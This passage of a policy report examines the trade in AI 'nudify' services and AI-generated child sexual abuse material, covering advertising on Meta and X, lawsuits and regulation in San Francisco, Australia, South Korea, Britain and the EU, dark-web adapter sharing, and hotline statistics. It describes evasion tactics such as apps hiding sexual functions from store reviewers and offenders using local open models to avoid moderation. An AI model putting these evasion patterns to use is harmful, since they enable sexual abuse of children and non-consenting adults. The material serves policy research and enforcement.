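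A larger network came to light in November. Senators told Meta in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) that the research group AI Forensics had linked 444 apps to more than 84,000 advertisements since the start of the year. Some of the apps hid sexual functions from the stores' reviewers. Meta said it had identified about 3,000 advertisements and already removed most of them. The counts may differ partly because Meta searched for particular web addresses, while AI Forensics looked for advertisements matching the whole network. In 2025, Meta had banned a company apparently linked to the network, but the company kept trying to advertise by other means. Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts in response to the findings, which suggests how many accounts a determined advertiser can use.

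Much of the promotion on X comes through posts rather than paid advertising. Graphika found that since April 2025 about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, had promoted one well-known nudify service. ISD found links to another tool posted more than 7,000 times by 3,674 accounts between November 2025 and April 2026, many with identical wording. Two websites received 82 percent of the 5,745 links to commercial nudify sites that ISD collected from X, which suggests that blocking a few addresses would cover most of the promotion until the operators changed them. As on Reddit, this would probably achieve more than suspending accounts.

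### How much an advertising ban could achieve

ISD's traffic figures suggest that removing advertisements would only slightly reduce visits to nudify websites. The ten largest sites would lose 2.7 percent of their visits if every display advertisement disappeared and nobody who had clicked on one found the site another way. Removing all social media traffic as well, which comes from ordinary posts and some paid ones, would bring the loss to 6.3 percent. Search engines send these sites four times as many visitors as social media and display advertising combined.

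This calculation credits each visit to the last step before it, although someone who discovers a site through an advertisement may later return directly. The direct visits therefore include people who would never have heard of the site without advertising. A rough correction is to assume that people return equally often however they first arrived, and to divide the direct visits among the other channels in proportion. Display advertising then accounts for

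4.39 million ÷ 76.45 million = 5.7 percent

of all visits, where 76.45 million is the number of visits that were not direct. Social media accounts for another 7.6 percent, search for 52.7 percent and referrals for 34 percent. For advertising and social media to account for a quarter of visits, the people they brought in would have to return more than three times as often as everyone else. That is possible but seems unlikely, since someone who searches for a nudify site already wants one.

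The ten largest sites may also be a poor basis for judging an advertising ban, because people already know them and they need advertising least. A new service has no returning customers and may not appear in search results yet, so advertising could bring in most of its first visitors. If police or a payment company closed one of the large sites, a ban could make it harder for a replacement to reach the closed site's customers, unless the new operator already had their contact details.

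Advertising probably also matters more for apps, because an app that hides its sexual functions cannot mention them in its store listing, so customers have to learn about them elsewhere. ISD's traffic figures do not include visits to the app stores. The senators' letter cites another TTP investigation, which found 332 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram containing apparent CSAM. Of these, 298 led to apps in Apple's or Google's store.

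Operators kept buying advertisements after Meta had removed thousands of them and closed the operators' accounts, which is further evidence that advertising brings in enough customers to pay for itself. Fraudsters who never deliver a picture may account for some of this spending, but probably not most of it.

Meta's June 2025 measures have not shown whether cutting off advertising reduces visits to nudify sites. Indicator's earlier traffic count showed no fall in visits to the leading sites, but so many advertisements continued to run that the sites never lost this advertising channel. Meta could test the effect itself, because it knows when it blocked each address.

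## Lawsuits, blocking and arrests in San Francisco, Australia and South Korea

Meta could sue the company behind CrushAI for breaking its advertising rules, but it could not shut down the nudify service. Governments have gone further. San Francisco sued the operators of nudify websites, Australia's online-safety regulator pressed operators to stop serving Australians, and South Korean police pursued the people who made and shared the images.

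| | San Francisco | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unfair competition law, backed by laws on intimate images and CSAM | Industry codes and standards under the Online Safety Act | Criminal law on sexual offences |
| Target | Operators of nudify websites | Operators with Australian customers | People who make, share, possess or watch the images |
| Main sanction | Court order and civil penalties | Penalties of up to A$49.5 million, removal from search results | Prison or a fine |
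| What officials counted | Sites closed or blocked | Services withdrawn, and visits before they left | Reports and suspects |

### San Francisco's case against the operators

Punishing customers does not shut down the service they used. Fortune (2024) reported that a Spanish juvenile court had sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over AI-generated nude images of their classmates, and that the tool used to make the images was still easy to find online. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 nudify websites. The sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024).

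A victim can rarely bring such a case herself. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that it is almost impossible to work out which website produced an image. California's Unfair Competition Law avoids this problem by letting a city attorney sue a business on behalf of the public for breaking other laws. San Francisco relied on state and federal laws against synthetic intimate imagery, sharing intimate images without consent, and CSAM. It asked the court to take the sites down, stop the owners from opening similar ones and impose civil penalties.

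The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that most of the sites claimed to require the consent of the person pictured but accepted any photograph, and that several would undress children. It also alleges that the sites exist because people adapted open models to make pornography, and that those adapted versions keep circulating after the original developer adds safeguards to a newer release. A court does not test these allegations when a defendant settles or does not respond. They are consistent with the operators' own descriptions of their sites, which Gibson and colleagues had collected.

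Itai Tech's four sites had about 57 million visits in six months, roughly a quarter of the total. Briver's two sites had about 5.5 million, less than 3 percent. Briver settled first. On 30 May 2025 the court approved a permanent injunction that bars the company and its owners from running any such website, and Briver agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

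In the same announcement, the City reported that ten of the most visited sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California", but it did not say which were offline everywhere. A site that blocks users in California loses its customers there, but someone in another state can still upload a photograph of a Californian.

Only Briver was under a judgment at that point, so at least eight of the ten sites had closed or left California without a judgment against them. The City credited help from some of the registrars and registries that manage web addresses. Some operators may also have withdrawn to avoid the lawsuit. Voluntary help from a registrar is much faster than a trial, but a web address is one of the cheapest things for an operator to replace.

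Progress then slowed. By February 2026 the City had extended the case to 22 sites, and Chiu said 11 of the original ones had shut down "at least in California", up from 10 eight months earlier. A second defendant had settled. The City expected default judgments against Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs and was still trying to serve court papers on another defendant.

A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant does not answer the claim. Collecting a penalty from an absent company in Estonia or Serbia, two of the places where Fortune located operators, would be difficult. But with a judgment, the City could seek orders compelling registrars, web hosts and payment companies to give help that is now voluntary. No default judgment in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026, so this approach is still untested.

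Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts warned the litigation could lead to free speech challenges under the First Amendment. Operators who settle or never appear in court do not raise that defence, so the City's results so far are weak evidence of whether it would win against an operator who fought the case.

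### Did the sites or their customers come back?

The City does not appear to have reported whether any of the closed sites returned under another name. The complaint describes one earlier move, in or after late May 2024, when an unidentified operator transferred its undressing tool to a new address and told customers that the functions and prices would stay the same. The new address had 166,000 views in about three months, while the old one had 22.5 million visits in six months. Many visitors to the old site probably never used the tool, since the site also offered other generated pornography. The gap still suggests that an operator can lose customers by moving, even when it tells them where to go.

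The lawsuit had no visible effect on the size of the worldwide trade. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and the ten busiest sites on ISD's list averaged about 54 million a month in the winter of 2025–26. ISD also counted general image editors, so the higher figure may not mean the trade grew.

Some sites blocked only one state, which would allow a better test. Researchers could build a synthetic control for California from visits in other states and check whether Californians' total visits to nudify websites fell after the blocks began. Counting all such sites would show whether customers had simply switched to other sites.

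In September 2026 prosecutors in New York took a different approach to galleries, obtaining a court order and seizing the domains of 12 websites with synthetic intimate imagery of about 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The case began with one victim's complaint. Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that prosecutors had charged no one and that the District Attorney acknowledged many similar sites were still running. Unless the police find the operators, the operators can probably rebuild the sites from their own copies of the material.

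### Australia's pressure to withdraw

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, got operators to leave the Australian market without a trial. The country's Online Safety Act requires online companies to follow codes and standards, some of which concern CSAM, and eSafety has applied them to foreign companies with Australian users. On 8 September 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that it had formally warned a company in Britain whose nudify services people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren.

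The company's three services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reported that the company had blocked Australians from all three by 27 November. That took less than 12 weeks, whereas San Francisco took more than nine months to obtain its first judgment.

In 2026 the regulator turned to new codes that required services capable of generating sexually explicit material to check that their users are adults. A provider in Argentina did not respond to eSafety's approaches, so eSafety formally directed it to comply within 14 days. If the provider refused, eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and order search engines to stop listing the site. Losing search listings may have been the more serious threat to a company with no Australian assets, since nudify websites get many of their visitors from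 search engines.

The provider's main service had 50,000 Australian visits a month. That service and two associated services restricted access for Australians the following month, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*.

Leaving Australia probably cost these operators very little. Their combined 150,000 Australian visits a month equal about 0.3 percent of the visits to the ten busiest sites on ISD's list. A company facing a large penalty would sensibly give up so small a market, since it could go on serving customers everywhere else.

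Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks* reports that the first three services also relaunched, under new ownership and with additional safety measures, including mandatory age checks. The change of owner makes it hard to tell whether the regulator removed a supplier or only interrupted one. The age checks keep children from using the services but do not protect a woman whose photograph an adult uploads.

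eSafety's published visit figures cover the period before the services withdrew, so they cannot show how many Australians moved to another site. Comparing Australian and New Zealand visits to all nudify sites before and after November 2025 would give a reasonable estimate, provided that no similar action took place in New Zealand. Age checks might still prevent a good deal of abuse if many customers are children, and South Korean police records suggest that many offenders are children.

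### Arrests in South Korea

In August 2024 South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms whose members shared fake sexual images of people they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August. In September the National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making synthetic intimate imagery from five years to seven. It also made possessing, buying or watching such material an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. From June 2025, police could also work undercover when victims were adults, not only when they were children.

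Reports to the police, which had averaged 1.85 a day earlier in the year, rose at once. They averaged 12.66 a day from 28 August to 25 September, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. The number of suspects also rose quickly.

| Period | Suspects in deepfake cases | Average per month | Share who were teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
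| January to July 2024 | 178 | 25 | 74% |
| January to November 2024 | 573 | 52 | 81% |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 | 136 | not given |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,438 | 120 | about 62% |
| January to July 2026 | 419 | 60 | not given |

The South Korean figures cover overlapping periods and use different definitions. The Korea Herald reported 1,553 deepfake cases for November 2024 to October 2025. Financial News reported 1,827 for the same crackdown because it included synthetic CSAM, and its count of 1,438 suspects also covers those cases. The 62 percent figure comes from The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025), which used the narrower definition. The 2026 figure comes from ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report.

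Annual totals are also inconsistent. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, reported that police recorded 52 cases in 2022 and 548 in 2024. But police had already received 964 reports by late October 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). The two sets of figures must measure different things, perhaps different offences or stages of a case, so the tenfold rise in Yoon's figures is poor evidence that offending rose tenfold.

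The word "arrest" in English-language reports is also misleading. In these cases it usually means that police identified a suspect without taking them into custody. Seol reports in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* that police detained only 59 of the 963 suspects in the first seven months of the crackdown.

### Why arrests can rise while offending falls

The number of cases that police solve depends on three things:

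cases solved = offences × share that victims report × share that police solve.

Suppose offenders commit 1,000 offences in a year, victims report 10 percent of them, and police make an arrest in half of the reported cases. That gives 50 arrests. The next year offenders commit only 700 offences, but after a publicity campaign victims report 30 percent, and police make an arrest in 80 percent of the reported cases. Arrests more than triple to 168, although offending has fallen by 30 percent.

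Both shares probably rose in South Korea. News of the chat rooms led people to check whether they were victims, and many of the offences they reported in September must have taken place earlier. Offenders are unlikely to have become seven times as active in the month that police started their campaign. Police also solved a larger share of cases. They solved 147 of the 297 reported from January to July 2024 (49 percent), according to Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Increase in Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, and 1,462 of the 1,827 in the later crackdown (80 percent). After the law changed, people who only possessed or watched the material could also become suspects.

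The rise in the share of solved cases is the best evidence that the crackdown had an effect, since offenders whose victims went to the police were much more likely to be identified. Some of the rise may be due to timing, because police often solve a case months after the report. The rise does not show how many offenders the crackdown deterred.

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* reported that daily reports peaked at an average of 17.57. Police credited their arrests for the later decline, but reports would also have fallen once victims had come forward about older offences. Reports did not return to their former level. Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives an average of 6.98 a day for the crackdown up to late November, which implies about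 4.4 a day after 25 September. The 1,827 cases in the following year average five a day.

The number of suspects per month in 2026 is about half the 2025 level. Offending may have declined, but police may also have counted fewer kinds of case or moved officers to other work. An annual survey that asks a representative sample the same questions would avoid these problems because it does not depend on victims going to the police. Mantzarlis cites a survey commissioned by UNICEF in which 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Repeating it in South Korea would show a trend.

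### What the share of teenagers means

The teenage share includes only suspects police identified, and teenagers are probably easier to identify. A pupil who makes an image of a classmate and shows it to friends leaves witnesses at school, while an adult who pays a website for an image of a stranger may leave none whom the victim knows. The share fell from 81 percent in 2024 to about 62 percent the following year, possibly because police moved on from school cases to ones that took longer to solve.

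About half of the 3,557 suspects in all online sex crimes, not just deepfakes, were teenagers. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) quotes a Seoul police team leader, Cho Seung-no, who found that many young offenders lacked "a sense of wrongdoing" and treated the images as entertainment for friends. This fits the idea of commoditization, because these offenders needed no technical skill and often had no criminal background. Police have not published which tools the offenders used, so it is unclear how many were customers of paid services.

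Longer sentences do not apply to the youngest offenders. Of the 573 suspects counted by November 2024, 94 were aged 10 to 13, too young for criminal punishment in South Korea, although a family court can order supervision or other measures. The crackdown also did little to restrict the supply of the tools. Police opened a preliminary inquiry into Telegram, but the figures they publicized were counts of individual suspects. As long as the tool stayed cheap and easy to find, other teenagers could replace those who stopped using it.

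### Britain's offence of supplying the tool

Ding and colleagues point out that several American state laws punish people for creating synthetic intimate imagery but don't clearly define who in the supply chain counts as the creator. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing it. Britain and the European Union have now passed laws aimed at the tools used to make it.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". Ministers added the offence after Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment, according to the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The maximum sentence is three years. Directors and managers are also liable if they consented to their company's offence or connived at it. A separate offence covers tools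 for making CSAM.

The main test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence could cover a website, a Telegram bot or an adapter that undresses people in photos. It probably doesn't cover the developer of a general-purpose open model. An adapter that reproduces a particular celebrity and carries no sexual label, like most of those on Civitai before its ban, is harder to classify. A defendant has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. None of the nudify websites that Gibson and colleagues examined checked for consent, so this defence would help few of them.

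The law may have its greatest effect on web hosts and other suppliers. A company that stores a nudify tool for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the tool was and acts promptly once it finds out. After a notice from police or a campaign group, a supplier could no longer claim ignorance and would have to withdraw its service or risk prosecution. Campaigners could therefore use the law without finding the tool's operator, though a supplier beyond the reach of British courts would face less risk of prosecution.

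The offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. This helps because many operators register companies in several countries, and the first company that eSafety warned was British. An operator with no link to Britain is harder to prosecute, even if it has British customers.

The offence took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law, and does not apply to earlier conduct. Few prosecutions could have reached a verdict by early December, and no conviction appears to have been reported. An early effect would more likely be sites withdrawing from Britain, which could be measured against ISD's check of which sites opened there on 1 April.

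### The European Union's ban

Sources give different dates for the EU's ban on nudify tools because the law entered into force before the ban applied. The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban has applied only since 2 December.

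The regulation adds to the list of prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. Companies may not put on the market an AI system that makes realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that makes CSAM. The ban applies if making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudify service. It also applies if such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The second condition could cover a general image editor or a chatbot such as Grok, which the British offence would reach only if a reasonable person thought the company supplied it for that use.

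The ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it generally does not apply to pictures that put a woman in a bikini. It may therefore push developers to switch from nude pictures to bikini ones, as some had already done to stay in the app stores.

The treatment of open models is less clear. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how the company released it, including as open source. A developer who cannot recall a model may therefore face weaker requirements than one who runs a chatbot. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, so the operator of a repository that only stores adapters could argue that it has not put a system on the market.

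The AI Act mostly does not cover private customers, because its duties do not apply to individuals who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home would have to be prosecuted under national criminal law. The ban targets the paid service, whose seller can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

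National authorities will enforce most of the ban. The European Commission will supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms, so it would deal with Grok on X. Neither had time to complete a case in the three days from 2 to 5 December 2026.

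## AI-generated child sexual abuse material on the dark web and by subscription

The new British and European laws on nudify tools also cover tools for making CSAM. Some offenders sell this material, but many give it away on the dark web. Researchers can record the prices on nudify websites, but they generally cannot lawfully collect CSAM, so most of what is known about the trade comes from hotlines, police and courts.

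### The script before generative AI

In *Child sexual abuse material on the darknet*, Leclerc, Drew and colleagues (2021) wrote a crime script describing how offenders use the dark web. They recruited 29 online investigators from four Australian police forces and based the script on interviews with the six who worked on the dark web. Each of the six described the offence step by step while the interviewer sketched it, and the researchers merged the sketches into one script with three phases.

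In the set-up phase, the offender looks for CSAM on the open web, learns that the dark web exists and finds a way in. In the completion phase, he uses a forum to get access to the material, hides his identity, deals with other members and then views or distributes images. In the continuation phase, some offenders leave, often because they find the dark web difficult or have no interest in other members. Others repeat the steps, and a few become more involved and gain status in the community.

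Leclerc and colleagues' script of how offenders use dark web forums includes no payment. Members contribute images and earn standing, so payment companies have no transactions to block. The image sellers Hutchings and Pastrana studied had to collect money from customers, which made payment a promising place to intervene. Leclerc and colleagues saw more promise in the open web, where most offenders begin and some return, because police can detect them more easily there.

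Six interviews are a small basis for a crime script, and investigators know most about the offenders they have pursued. *A Crime Script Analysis of Child Sexual Exploitation Material Fora* (van der Bruggen and Blokland, 2020) uses a source closer to the offenders, police-obtained messages between members of four dark web forums. Both studies predate the public release of capable image generators.

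### New images of past victims

Before open generative models, most forum members shared abuse images made by others. Making new ones required access to a child, in person or online. An open model removes that requirement, and an adapter lets an offender choose which child the new images will resemble.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline for CSAM, is one of the few organizations in the world with legal permission to search for it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that one dark web forum offered 202 models in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors, influencers or young athletes. In 2024, the hotline saw one offender share links to models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe he is still active.

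Open models let anyone with an adapter make new images of a particular victim, long after the abuse has ended and the abuser has gone to prison. This is probably the most serious change they have made to the trade, since offenders used to be limited to the images her abuser had taken. The hotline describes one survivor, whom it calls Olivia, who was abused from the age of three to eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained adapters on the old images and offered these adapters as free downloads.

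The adapters have also changed how forum members gain status. Members swap training material and models, and some discussions about building models have drawn tens of thousands of views. One man who makes adapters and videos has received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum.

Offenders on these forums prefer open models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, because the models run on their own computers and no company moderates the output. Some forums ban members who try to use large online services, since the services' records could identify them. In January 2026, analysts did find 16 images that an offender said he had made with Grok, three of which were illegal in Britain, but they could not verify his claim. Other members seemed unwilling to risk using it.

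Generative AI has also made the dark web less necessary. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation's hotline found companion chatbots on the open web that simulated child characters and could generate illegal images. Some members of the public had reached them through advertisements on mainstream social media, according to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Customers of such a service skip most of the set-up phase that Leclerc and colleagues described, and they should also be easier for police to find.

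### Free exchange, commission and subscription

On dark web forums, offenders mostly share AI-generated CSAM for free, and the hotline's analysts saw nobody openly selling it there. On the open web, sellers advertise their material or paid courses and often direct customers to an encrypted messaging app. One advertisement the hotline quotes asked $88 for a collection of videos, though its wording doesn't make clear whether they were AI-generated. Courts have dealt with one seller who took commissions and another who sold subscriptions.

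| | Hugh Nelson, England | Subscription seller, Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| What customers bought | Images made to order | Access to a collection |
| Price | £80 for a new character, £10 for each further image | At least €12 per subscriber on average, if all 273 paid |
| Known earnings | About £5,000 in 18 months | At least €3,329 in eight months |
| Sentence | 18 years, plus six on extended licence | 18 months |

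Nelson took requests in encrypted chatrooms. People sent him ordinary photographs of children they knew, and he turned them into abuse images with a 3D character generator, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures* (2024). He also gave some images away. At his prices, £5,000 would have paid for about 60 new characters or just under 500 further images, so the number of items he sold probably lies between the two.

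Nelson relied mainly on a different kind of software, so his case shows the danger of a trade in commissioned images more than the effect of open models. Each customer who sent a photograph was asking for sexual images of a child he knew and could perhaps reach. Police who identify such a customer may also find a child at immediate risk.

Nelson's sentence is a poor guide to what a court would give someone who had only sold images. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed* lists 16 charges to which he pleaded guilty, including three of encouraging the rape of a child under 13 and one of attempting to cause a child to engage in sexual activity.

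In Denmark, a man in his twenties made 36,209 images and distributed them through a website, a chat channel and a paid subscription between March and November 2023. The district court that tried him heard that he had set up his own site because ordinary sites had excluded him over what his images showed (Retten i Randers, 2025). The exclusions led him to sell to subscribers, whom police could later trace.

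This man almost certainly ran the platform behind Operation Cumberland, the international police action that Europol, the EU's police agency, supported in February 2025. NSK's *Årsberetning*, the annual report of Denmark's special crime unit, traces the operation to an East Jutland case then before the Supreme Court. B.T.'s *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026) reports that the Randers man's appeal was the first case on generated CSAM to reach that court. The published dates conflict, since Europol put the main suspect's arrest in November 2024 but the Danish charges describe what he possessed on 15 November 2023. Prosecutors filed those charges in November 2024, which may explain the discrepancy.

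Europol described the subscription price as a "symbolic online payment", according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Danish police identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025). The seller's known earnings average about €12 per subscriber for up to eight months of access, which supports Europol's description and is roughly the price of the smallest pack of credits on a nudify website. The seller told the court that he wanted to keep paedophiles away from real abuse images.

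The court found no evidence that generated material has that effect. The hotline argues that it has the opposite effect, and cites a 2021 Finnish survey in which 44 percent of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children. The respondents were anonymous dark web users, and the survey had no comparison group. It also predates realistic generated images. The result is a reason to doubt the claim that generated images are a safe substitute, but it does not show how often viewing them leads to abuse.

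### What the hotline counts measure

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025, a relatively small share of all the abuse imagery it acted on. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Of the AI-generated videos, 65 percent fell into the most serious category under English law, compared with 43 percent of criminal videos not made with AI.

The number of videos rose far more than the total. The hotline counted 15,036 generated items over 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. The total grew by about 15 percent, while still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. This fits the analysts' impression that some offenders switched from pictures to video after developers released several open video models in 2025.

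The number of reports containing such material rose more quickly, from 193 to 491. But the Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges that its count depends on where analysts look and what the public sends in. One busy forum could change a year's figures considerably. The count may also be too low because analysts label an item as generated only when its source or file information indicates this. As generated images become harder to distinguish from photographs, more of them may be counted as photographs.

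The equivalent figure for the United States is much larger and much less informative. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) states in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) that its CyberTipline received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI. Most of them came from one company.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Submissions by Amazon AI Services with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
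| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools | More than 145,000 |
| A link to generative AI, with too little detail to say more | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data, not counting Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |

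The total is 22 times the 67,000 reports for 2024, but a company can greatly increase the national figure by checking more files or reporting them differently, even if offenders' behaviour does not change. Without Amazon's submissions, the total is about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure. Only about 185,000 reports, an eighth of the total, clearly concern something a user did.

The count also misses much of the offending that the IWF describes, because companies report what they find on their own systems and do not see what someone does with an open model at home. If an offender moved from an online service to a downloaded model, the American figure would fall even if they committed just as many offences.

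Public reports have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Save the Children Denmark received 4,069 reports of suspected AI-generated CSAM in the first half of 2026, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Dom stadfæstet* (2026), and passed 377 on to the police.

### Takedown and hash lists

Hotlines ask hosts to remove illegal images. They also share lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognize a known file when someone uploads it again. Hash lists work well against a fixed stock of images because one analyst's assessment can block copies on many platforms. A newly generated image is not on the list until somebody finds and assesses it.

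Removing copies is worthwhile for survivors whether or not it deters anyone. In a 2017 Canadian survey cited by the IWF, nearly 70 percent of survivors constantly feared being recognized by someone who had seen the images, and 30 percent said this had already happened. But the IWF's figures cover only the material it found, and neither they nor NCMEC's measure how much takedowns reduced the amount of CSAM people saw.

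Removing an adapter should prevent more abuse material than removing one of its images, since an adapter can make any number of images. A hotline could list the fingerprints of adapters as well as images, so that repositories could refuse them. The list would not affect copies on private computers or in encrypted groups, where the IWF suspects much of this exchange takes place. Some newer models also need only a single reference image to imitate a child, which makes adapters less important.

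Generated images can also slow the search for real victims, because investigators who find an unfamiliar image have to work out whether it shows a child who needs help. The Australian and New Zealand Police (2025) both warned that this diverts officers from finding real victims, though neither published figures on the time lost.

### Arrests and the missing laws

Operation Cumberland led to 25 arrests and 33 house searches, in which police seized 173 devices, according to The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests*. Those arrested were about 9 percent of the 273 subscribers, although police expected to arrest more. Two of those arrested were Australian men, and the Australian Federal Police allege that officers found child abuse material on devices in both men's homes.

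The payments were valuable evidence because they left a record of customers, which free forums do not have. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* describes how police in Banja Luka used legal orders for account and transaction records to identify a suspect who had subscribed through PayPal. Levchenko and colleagues wanted payment companies to cut sellers off, which is still a sensible aim for nudify websites. With CSAM, an account that police know about may be more useful to them if it stays open, because its records can lead to the buyers.

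Europol said the lack of national legislation had made Cumberland "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. The images showed no real children, and some countries did not clearly prohibit CSAM of that kind. The Danish seller argued that Denmark was one of them. In January 2025 the district court convicted him but suspended 12 months of a 15-month sentence, mainly because prosecutors had not shown that his models had been trained on real abuse images. An appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months in June 2025 and suspended none of it. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence on 15 October 2026 and ruled that courts should not consider whether the children in such images are presumably fictional.

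The Danish ruling simplifies future prosecutions in Denmark. In the United States, 45 states explicitly prohibit generated or computer-edited CSAM, but a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of it, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. An EU directive that would require every member state to prohibit such material was still under negotiation in early 2026.

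Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2024) studied 17 discussions on a dark web forum for offenders whom the police had not caught. Some wrote that fear of detection by police, family or friends deterred them from continuing, as did guilt and an awareness of the harm to children. The study did not measure how much they offended. The prospect of jail did not stop the Danish seller, who told a contact in July 2023 that he would be in jail within a year anyway and was still distributing images that November.

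No published study has measured whether Cumberland or Nelson's conviction reduced the trade. The number of videos the IWF found rose sharply in the year of the Cumberland arrests, but new video models appeared that same year, so the rise is not evidence that the arrests failed. Earlier police operations against darknet drug markets removed particular sites, but most of the trade recovered. Free forums might recover even more easily, since their members do not depend on anyone's profits. Researchers with access to a forum could count new posts before and after widely reported arrests and, if they knew members' locations, compare countries where police had and had not acted.

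### Britain's offence of possessing a generator

While the Crime and Policing Act was still a bill, the Internet Watch Foundation described its separate offence for CSAM tools as covering anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "CSA image-generator". Britain's offence for tools that undress adults covers making and supplying them but does not mention possession.

A possession offence matters because an offender who runs a model at home no longer needs a supplier. Without it, police who found an adapter for making abuse images would also have to find the images or prove some other crime. The offence could also deter people from keeping such files, as South Korea hoped to deter people from possessing synthetic intimate imagery. But police still have to find the file, and will usually do so only after seizing a computer for another reason.

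The bill also extended an older law against child abuse manuals to cover guides to making generated abuse images, so prosecutors can act against people who write or share such guides. Both measures are too recent for anyone to have shown that they reduce offending, and as in South Korea, the number of prosecutions alone would not show whether they do.

### Cleaner training data

Developers can remove CSAM before they train a model. The 12,000 reports to NCMEC about training data show that some companies are checking their data for it and finding it. Sparing the victims a further use of their images is sufficient reason to remove it.

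The IWF points out that a general model can combine things it has learned separately, so removing only known abuse images from the training data may not be enough. The developer may also have to keep adult sexual content separate from pictures of children, or leave it out of the data altogether. Even then, someone can fine-tune an open model on illegal images after its release.

The comparison between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion does not settle the question, because OpenAI both filtered its training data and kept its model behind its own interface. A better test would compare open models that differ mainly in their training data and count how often hotlines find each one named in the metadata of illegal images. Hotlines already see some of this metadata, although offenders can remove it. Any benefit would come slowly, because offenders can keep using older models.

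### Liability for model providers

Holding providers liable would give companies a reason to test their models and filter their data before release. Testing for this harm is legally awkward because a test that finds the problem produces illegal material. The British government has decided to let authorized bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) run these tests. The IWF notes, however, that companies have no legal duty to test a model before release or to share their results.

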